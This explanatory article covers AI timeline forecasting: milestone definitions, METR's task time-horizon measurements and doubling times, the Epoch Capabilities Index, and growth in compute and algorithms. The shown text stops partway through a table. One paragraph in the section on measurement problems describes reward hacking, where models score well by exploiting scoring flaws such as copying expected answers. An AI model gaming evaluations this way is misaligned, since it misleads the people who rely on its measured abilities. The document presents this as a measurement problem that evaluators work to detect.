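# Forecasting AI timelines from benchmark trends and compute growth, and the effect of deployment delays

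## What a timeline forecast predicts and what goes into it

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2010, based on the number of operations per second in a human brain. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report started from the computing power needed to train something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median of 2050. Forecasters now have more direct evidence, because they can measure how AI systems perform on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and extend the trend. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, recounts this history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), which introduced its own benchmark-based AI Futures Model.

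### Medians and tails

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over dates. For each date it gives the forecaster's probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the date at which that probability reaches 50%, and it is often the only number that gets repeated. Here are two invented forecasters who share one:

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
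|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Forecaster B | 2028 | 2032 | 2070 |

A headline would report "2032" for both forecasters. However, B sees a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by 2028, while A thinks that is less likely. B also thinks it quite possible that the milestone won't have arrived by 2050, which A has almost ruled out. Someone who has to prepare for an early arrival or a long wait needs to know which forecaster is right.

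Real forecasts tend to look like B's. Eli Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, has its 10th percentile in June 2027, its median in January 2030 and its 90th percentile in October 2070. The 10th percentile is less than three years before the median, while the 90th is about four decades after it. The forecast is lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive in the past, but many things could delay it for a very long time.

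In a lopsided distribution like this, the median also differs from the single most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people during 2027, which was the team's most likely year when they published. Their medians were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note to the page to clear up confusion about this. A scenario also differs from a forecast in its details. Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and knew that many of the details were individually unlikely.

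Some forecast distributions never reach 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of AI experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do almost everything) exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. For a person who held exactly those views, the overall median would fall between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

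### Milestones

People use "AGI" to mean so many things that the AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term and forecasts narrower milestones, three of which recur in its work.

The **Automated Coder (AC)** is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model's stricter version, an AI running on 5% of the company's present-day computing power could do the coding by itself as fast as the human coders could without any AI. This definition doesn't require the AI to know which experiments are worth running.

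The **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** also has that skill, which is called research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the SAR threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, not only AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any 10% of these jobs at the same time using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power, but it need not do all of them at once.

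A forecaster who expects AC in 2029 and one who expects TED-AI in 2031 may hold identical views, because they are predicting different milestones. An AI can write all of a company's code while people still choose the experiments, and it can run the experiments while still being a poor lawyer. Forecasters treat the milestones separately. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR was likely to arrive during 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

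Small differences in wording also matter. *AI 2027* came with a forecast for a "superhuman coder", which had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster and each copied 30 times. AC is an easier target, so comparing a superhuman-coder forecast made in 2025 with an AC forecast made in 2026 makes the shift toward earlier arrival look too large. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the community median in July 2026 was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one. The dates are about three years apart because the "general" AI has to meet a longer list of requirements.

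### Three dates for the same task

Even a fixed milestone involves three separate dates: when AI can do a task, when AI developers use it for that task, and when the wider economy does. For example, an AI company might train a model in January that can test software, and its own engineers might switch to it by spring, after connecting it to their code and learning how far to trust it. A bank with forty-year-old systems, outside auditors and a contract with a testing firm might take several more years. The deployment lag is the delay between the first date and widespread use.

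Most milestones in this field concern the first date, though the wording of some suggests the others. AC is a test of ability, and a company could reach it without dismissing anyone, although it sounds like a measure of layoffs. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could choose to build a system for it and finish in less than a year, so a task can be feasible months before any system exists that does it.

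Other definitions are closer to the later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition of AGI requires it to be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor, so a highly capable model that stays inside a lab would not count. Cotra's 2050 forecast was for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. AI could not have that effect until a great many people were using it.

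Respondents can unknowingly answer a question about one date as if it were about another. Grace and colleagues got a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, though the two ought to be nearly the same event. The researchers do not know what causes the gap of about 70 years. One possibility they raise is that some people answered the question about occupations as if it were about adoption, despite being instructed otherwise.

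### From computing power to a date

A mechanistic model derives its date step by step from a chain of causes. One of the simplest appears in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, on which it draws. It forecasts yet another milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

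The forecast starts with computing power and algorithms. Let C be a developer's computing power and S the efficiency of its software. Their product, C × S, is effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as extra hardware. METR assumes that C grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that S was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Effective compute therefore starts out growing thirteenfold a year.

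That measures inputs rather than what the AI can do. The second link is a capability score. The AI Futures Model originally used the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. Another option is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks.

The forecaster then has to decide which score counts as reaching the milestone, which requires judgment rather than measurement. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether a time horizon of one month would be enough for AC, or whether AC would require a horizon of a hundred years. The model extends the trend to the chosen threshold and gives the effective compute at that point.

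METR skips the score and goes straight from effective compute to f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate. Its formula amounts to this:

f = 1 / (1 + (E½ / (C × S))^v)

Here E½ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises after that. METR assumes 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/v is 3, effective compute has to grow about 20-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%, and almost a million-fold to raise it to 99%. At thirteenfold growth a year, a million-fold increase takes a little over five years. If AI could automate half of the tasks in January 2026, the top of METR's range, this rough calculation puts 99% in 2031.

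It leaves out what automation does to the growth rate itself, which is the fourth link. METR writes the growth of software efficiency as

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labor. As AI takes over tasks, people crowd into the ones that remain, so at 50% automation their labor goes twice as far and at 99% a hundred times as far. The exponent α shrinks that gain severely. With α at 0.2, inside METR's range, a hundredfold increase in labor raises research output only 2.5-fold. The term C^ζ stands for the computing power that experiments need, and β for the way further improvements get harder to find. The new, higher S goes back into effective compute, and the loop starts again. This loop depends on the second of the three dates: an AI speeds up research only once researchers are using it.

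These two models cover only what happens inside the AI company and leave out the last link, deployment in the wider economy. METR points to GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, as one that includes effects on the broader economy and how they feed back into AI progress. To get the third date from the other two models, a forecaster has to add the deployment lag separately.

The modeler runs such a chain many times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain parameters from their plausible ranges. This produces a distribution of arrival dates, which forecasters often adjust before giving their final forecast. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved a model median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. A published median may therefore be either a model's output or a person's opinion after looking at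 that output.

Expert surveys and prediction markets ask people directly for the date or the odds. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 researchers give three pairs of years and probabilities per question, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Respondents can consider anything they like, including wars and laws that no model covers. But they can't easily show which belief produced their answer, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The 50% point for machines that outperform humans at every task was 17 years away when people named the year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave the probability for a given year. Models also involve guesswork, and the AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values rest on data, but in a model readers can see where the guesses are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025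 AI progress* reports that Lifland expects AGI far sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, and that a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about real ability. Two people who agree on every future benchmark score can therefore still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In a model, that disagreement appears as different values for the threshold, but it isn't visible in a survey median.

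### The assumption of full speed

Many of these dates are conditional. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts hold if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the group's November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasts therefore leave out delays from a law that halts large training runs, a treaty, or a company's decision to wait before training its next model. The survey by Grace and colleagues set a looser condition for its question about tasks, that science continues without major negative disruption. This condition would also rule out a catastrophic war.

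Assuming that development continues at full speed can move a forecast's median a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2028 at full speed, and separately sees a 30% chance that governments or companies hold development back past that date. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the forecaster's overall median is later than 2028. The assumption matters even more because some forecasters advocate slowing development. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, in the same post that gives their dates.

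A full-speed forecast leaves out only deliberate slowdowns. It still accounts for shortages of chips, energy, investment or skilled staff, because these slow the growth of two inputs, computing power and labor. It also accounts for the chance that the methods stop working. METR separates a stall in progress from a deliberate slowdown, and expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless one of them happens.

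## Measuring the benchmark trend with task time horizons

An ordinary benchmark score is hard to extend into the future. It cannot go above 100%, and a score of 85% gives little idea of what work a model could take over. The time horizon instead measures an AI's ability in human working time, which has no ceiling in principle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the measure.

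### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come from three collections. RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems, HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and SWAA is a set of short software tasks. A task might be to look up a fact, write a function or train a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and its human time is the geometric mean of the successful ones. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the human time is two hours. These professionals have never seen the task before, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons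 of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, who would be slower than someone who already knew the code.

The AI then attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its successive steps, and tunes this setup on a small set of practice tasks. In the real test, the model attempts each task six times independently, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. The roughly one thousand runs take at least a week or two, including repairs and checks.

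Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In the notation of the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time and p is the chance that the AI completes a task of that length. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. To get the 50% time horizon, set p to one half. The left side becomes zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, and the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds of success are four to one and the left side is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is shorter.

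For example, in August 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. These two numbers determine the curve, with β about 0.57 and α about 4.0 when t is in minutes. The curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The gap between its two horizons is typical. An earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) put 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of 50% horizons.

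A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Combining separate short tasks doesn't make a long one. A thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. The long tasks that METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

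### How fast the horizon has been doubling

On the original suite of 170 tasks, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR released a second version, described in its *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. The table compares the two versions, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses where METR gives them.

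| | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period agree partly because they share data. METR didn't rerun the oldest models on the new tasks, so the version 1.1 trend reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

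The figures since 2023 are more informative, and they show how much the trend depends on which tasks are in the suite. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. Lowering the early estimates and raising the late ones made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time was a fifth shorter even though the models hadn't changed. METR says it had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks and thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

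In both columns, later starting years also give shorter doubling times. One possible reason is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Another is that growth stayed exponential but sped up once, around 2024. These explanations lead to very different forecasts and are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original one. It also has more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgment, where models remain weaker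 than at coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days, which falls between version 1.1's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The newest figure supports the faster recent pace over the old seven-month doubling time, but it doesn't show the doubling time shrinking any further. Because the tasks changed again, the comparison is only approximate.

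### Extending the trend to a work month

Multiplying the number of doublings still needed by the doubling time turns such a trend into a date. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A work month, or 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long, and since log₂(13.9) is 3.8, the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach it. At 131 days per doubling this takes 498 days, until June 2027, and at the long-run rate of 196 days it takes 745 days, until February 2028.

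However, the 12 hours is itself very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from each end of the interval gives these dates:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | At 131 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 652 days (November 2027) | 976 days (October 2028) |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 498 days (June 2027) | 745 days (February 2028) |
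| 66 hours | 1.3 | 175 days (July 2026) | 263 days (October 2026) |

The dates run from July 2026 to October 2028, and most of that spread comes from the starting point. At a fixed 131 days per doubling, moving the starting point from one end of its interval to the other changes the date by 477 days. Switching between the two doubling times, with the start fixed at 12 hours, changes it by 247 days. For a milestone this close, knowing where AI is now matters as much as knowing the doubling time. The doubling time matters more for a distant milestone, because the forecaster multiplies it by more doublings.

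The later measurement can be used to check the table. By November 20, 2026, about 290 days after the release of Opus 4.6, a 12-hour horizon should have grown to 55 hours at the faster rate or 33 hours at the slower one. The measured horizon was about 40 hours, or one work week, which falls between these central estimates. The 66-hour starting point was too high, because at either rate the horizon would have reached a work month before November. A starting point near 5.3 hours is harder to rule out, because it would have required a doubling about every 100 days, which is close to METR's newest estimate.

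A new extrapolation from 40 hours needs 2.1 more doublings to reach a work month. At 110 days each, they would take about 226 days from the November update, which gives a date in July 2027. That is within weeks of the June 2027 date in the table, even though the starting measurement, task suite and doubling time are all different.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had made a similar forecast in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours to allow for a faster recent trend, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By November, the longest measured horizon was about equal to her 80th percentile for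 the end of the year.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

The wide interval for Opus 4.6 is mostly a result of saturation, which happens when a model can do nearly everything in the test. To locate the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. A model with a one-hour horizon fails many of the tasks, so the data locate that point well. If a model succeeds at almost everything up to eight hours, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks, and one or two lucky runs can change it a lot. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks.

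Adding more long tasks to the suite reduces the uncertainty in the time horizon estimates. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original suite and 2.3 times with version 1.1. But long tasks are expensive to time, because people have to be paid for days of work and many of them fail the task. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that an expert had set the time for 29% of tasks because the timings were missing or unusable. The human data are therefore weakest for the longest tasks, which is the range where the newest models' time horizons fall.

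*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis without treating the human times as exactly known, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in one direction as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

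The doubling time would not change if METR's human times were all off by the same factor, because every model's horizon would be off by that factor too. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date of a work-month horizon by about 157 days at a doubling time of 131 days. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious because it changes the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, though this can't be checked with the public data. If it did, METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

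In an early check on the human times, METR repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, an outside benchmark of real software problems whose human times came from other people's estimates instead of timed attempts. Growth was again exponential, but METR's announcement of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives a doubling time of under three months, less than half that of the main result. The check therefore supports exponential growth more than it supports the main result's doubling time.

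Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by copying the expected answer from a file. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. Any missed hacks count as successes and make the measured horizon too long. If newer models are better at finding loopholes, missed hacks would also make the trend look steeper than it is.

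The software used to run the model also has some effect. For version 1.1, METR moved from its own testing system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, the estimated time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for OpenAI's o3 and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both changes were well inside the confidence intervals, and METR attributes most of the difference between versions to the tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. These effects would matter little over a trend that runs from minutes to days, but they are a reason not to read anything into a 20% difference between two models.

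### Whether every doubling means the same

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂(t)), that could bend to fit the data as long as difficulty never fell as tasks got longer.

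The fitted curve was mostly close to a straight line but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI, so a model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 has improved very little, although the increase looks large on METR's chart. To test whether the extra flexibility helped, the two researchers fitted their curves to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their average predictions beat those from a straight line on all 12 measures. The gain came mostly from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the corrected horizon fell outside METR's original confidence interval.

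For the strongest models the two approaches give nearly the same horizon, so the correction hardly changes the starting point of a forecast made today. It matters more for the slope. Version 1.1's trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, inside the flat region, so some of the rapid growth since then may have come from a range where the horizon was easy to lengthen. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that the method doesn't force it, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

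Their result also makes the future of the trend more uncertain. The suite's tasks go up to about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty might rise steeply with human time or level off again. Going from a work-week horizon to a work-month one could be a small step or a very large one, and researchers can't tell which from the straight part of the curve they have already measured.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Higher scores generally mean better models, but whereas one degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, an equal increase in an AI score could correspond to a tiny improvement or a huge one. For some kinds of work, such as scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few would already transform the world, and further gains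 in the success rate would add comparatively little. If scores only rank models, Lewis argues, they can't be used to answer questions such as whether progress is accelerating.

This is a strong objection to claims like "AI is improving exponentially", because progress that is steady on one scale speeds up on another, and nobody can show which scale is right. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of a date. Someone who believes that an AI with a one-month horizon could do a certain job needs to know when the horizon will reach a month, not whether the last doubling was a bigger improvement than the first. The forecaster still has to assume that the line will stay straight, and Lewis's point applies to that assumption. The line has been straight for several years on one particular set of tasks, and no theory explains why it should be.

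In their re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's horizon and also its general ability on the tasks, without converting the latter into human time. After rescaling, the ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able the models are at this kind of task, even where the minutes and hours on its axis are wrong.

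### How METR answers its critics

METR accepts many of the criticisms of the time horizon, and its replies are mostly about what people can conclude from the metric. Critics often complain that a 50% success rate is too low to be useful. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a very similar rate. It doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks would make the result unreliable.

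Other critics ask why the trend should be exponential. In the original data, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises toward infinity as it approaches a fixed date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a fair reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

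The most frequent objection is that the tasks are nearly all about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on benchmarks from other fields. For science questions, math contests and competitive programming, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For tasks that require the AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, doubling only about 0.6 times a year. For questions about videos, the time humans needed was a poor predictor of what AI found difficult, so the measure may not be suitable there. The exponential pattern therefore extends well beyond software, but an AI's horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to its horizon in another field.

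METR also acknowledges that very long horizons are hard to interpret. All of the tasks in its main suite are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve working with others. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do so with no feedback at all. METR says there is no right answer because none of the tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person. Forecasters who set their threshold at a horizon of months or years are therefore choosing a value that nobody has yet defined.

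### Combining benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with saturation differently. Any single benchmark can only distinguish between models in the middle of its range, because bad and terrible models both score near 0%, and good and excellent ones both score near 100%. Models soon improve past that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale with a wider range, linking them through models that were tested on more than one.

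Their method assigns every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Here is an invented case with three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | not taken | 0 |
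| Model Y | 90% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Model Z | 98% | 60% | 4.0 |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, model X's score of 50% on it means that X's capability is also 0, and model Y's score of 90% puts Y at 2.2. Because Y scores only 20% on the hard test, that test's difficulty must be about 3.6. Model Z's score of 60% on the hard test then puts Z at 4.0. Z beats Y by only 8 points on the easy test, compared with Y's 40-point lead over X, but the two gains are of similar size on the combined scale. X and Z are also on the same scale, although X never took the hard test. The real index has far more models and benchmarks, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the scores.

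With the ECI, researchers can keep measuring progress as long as people keep making harder benchmarks, and they can include models that METR has never tested. The drawback is that an ECI score of 166 doesn't correspond to anything familiar, the way a 40-hour time horizon corresponds to a week of work. To get a date from the ECI, a forecaster must decide how many points an Automated Coder would need, or convert points into time horizons by comparing models that have both. Lewis's objection also applies to the ECI. One point always means the same change in the predicted odds of success on a given benchmark, but not necessarily the same amount of progress in any wider sense.

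A single overall score can also hide differences that matter for a forecast. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Astra leads overall because of mathematics, where it set a record of 170. The software score is therefore more useful for forecasting automated coding.

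The index is most useful as a check on METR's trend because it draws on a much wider set of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined the ECI and three other measures and found a clear acceleration in several of them. The acceleration seems to coincide with the release in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The acceleration makes it less likely that METR's shorter doubling time since 2024 merely results from its choice of tasks. But these measures lean heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Anthropic tracks its own models with an internal version of the index, the AECI.

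## Training compute, better algorithms and their limits

The time horizon and the ECI measure the results of AI development. Their trends depend mainly on training runs getting larger and training methods getting better. A forecaster who expects either kind of progress to slow down can't simply extrapolate the trends.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute, C, multiplied by software efficiency, S. C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Better algorithms or better data raise S. If a new method reaches the same capability as an older one with a third of the compute, its S is three times as high.

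Suppose C grows fivefold a year and S threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two. Forecasters usually take logarithms so that they can add the two contributions. Compute contributes 0.70 powers of ten a year and algorithms contribute 0.48, for a total of 1.18. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, or three powers of ten, is about two and a half years away. If S grew tenfold a year instead, the milestone would be 1.8 years away.

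In her 2020 biological anchors report, Cotra estimated when cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms would make a brain-sized training run affordable. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, or grow about 16-fold in a decade. At threefold a year, it would grow about 59,000-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that underestimating algorithmic progress may have made her 2050 median more than a decade too late.

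Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model also measured progress in effective compute, but it focused on the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson assumed that harder tasks need more effective compute, and that automating the easier ones speeds up research on software and chips. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined its own estimate of the compute required for transformative AI with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and chip prices, and gave a high chance of such AI by 2050.

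The AI Futures Model still uses effective compute and a feedback loop like Davidson's. It sets the threshold from measured trends such as the time horizon, so it no longer requires an estimate of the compute needed to train a brain.

### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Increases in training costs (3.5-fold a year) and chip performance per dollar (1.49-fold a year) roughly account for this growth, since together they would increase compute 5.2-fold a year. If the trend continued until 2030, developers could train models with about 3,000 times as much compute as at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

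The fivefold figure is least certain for the newest models, because their developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Other measures of computing power have grown more slowly. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about future training runs, finds that the raw power of the largest training systems grows by a factor of about 3.55 a year, based on a comparison of the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site planned for 2026.

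| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5x | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4x | Epoch AI |
| Raw power of the largest training system, 2022–2026 | 3.55x | *Slowdown After 2028* |
| All installed AI computing power, 2025 | about 3x | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5x | Epoch AI |

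Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because a developer can run its chips for longer, devote more of them to training, or buy a larger share of the world's supply. Each of these has a limit. METR's assumption of 2.6-fold growth is close to the bottom row of the table, so it is conservative compared with how fast the largest runs have grown.

### How fast algorithms are improving

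Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. A 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which many forecasts use, fitted a statistical model to data from several years of language models. Ho and colleagues later repeated the analysis using the combined scale behind the ECI, and also looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made similar comparisons at many levels of capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) attributed to algorithms any growth in METR's time horizons that training compute couldn't explain.

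| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
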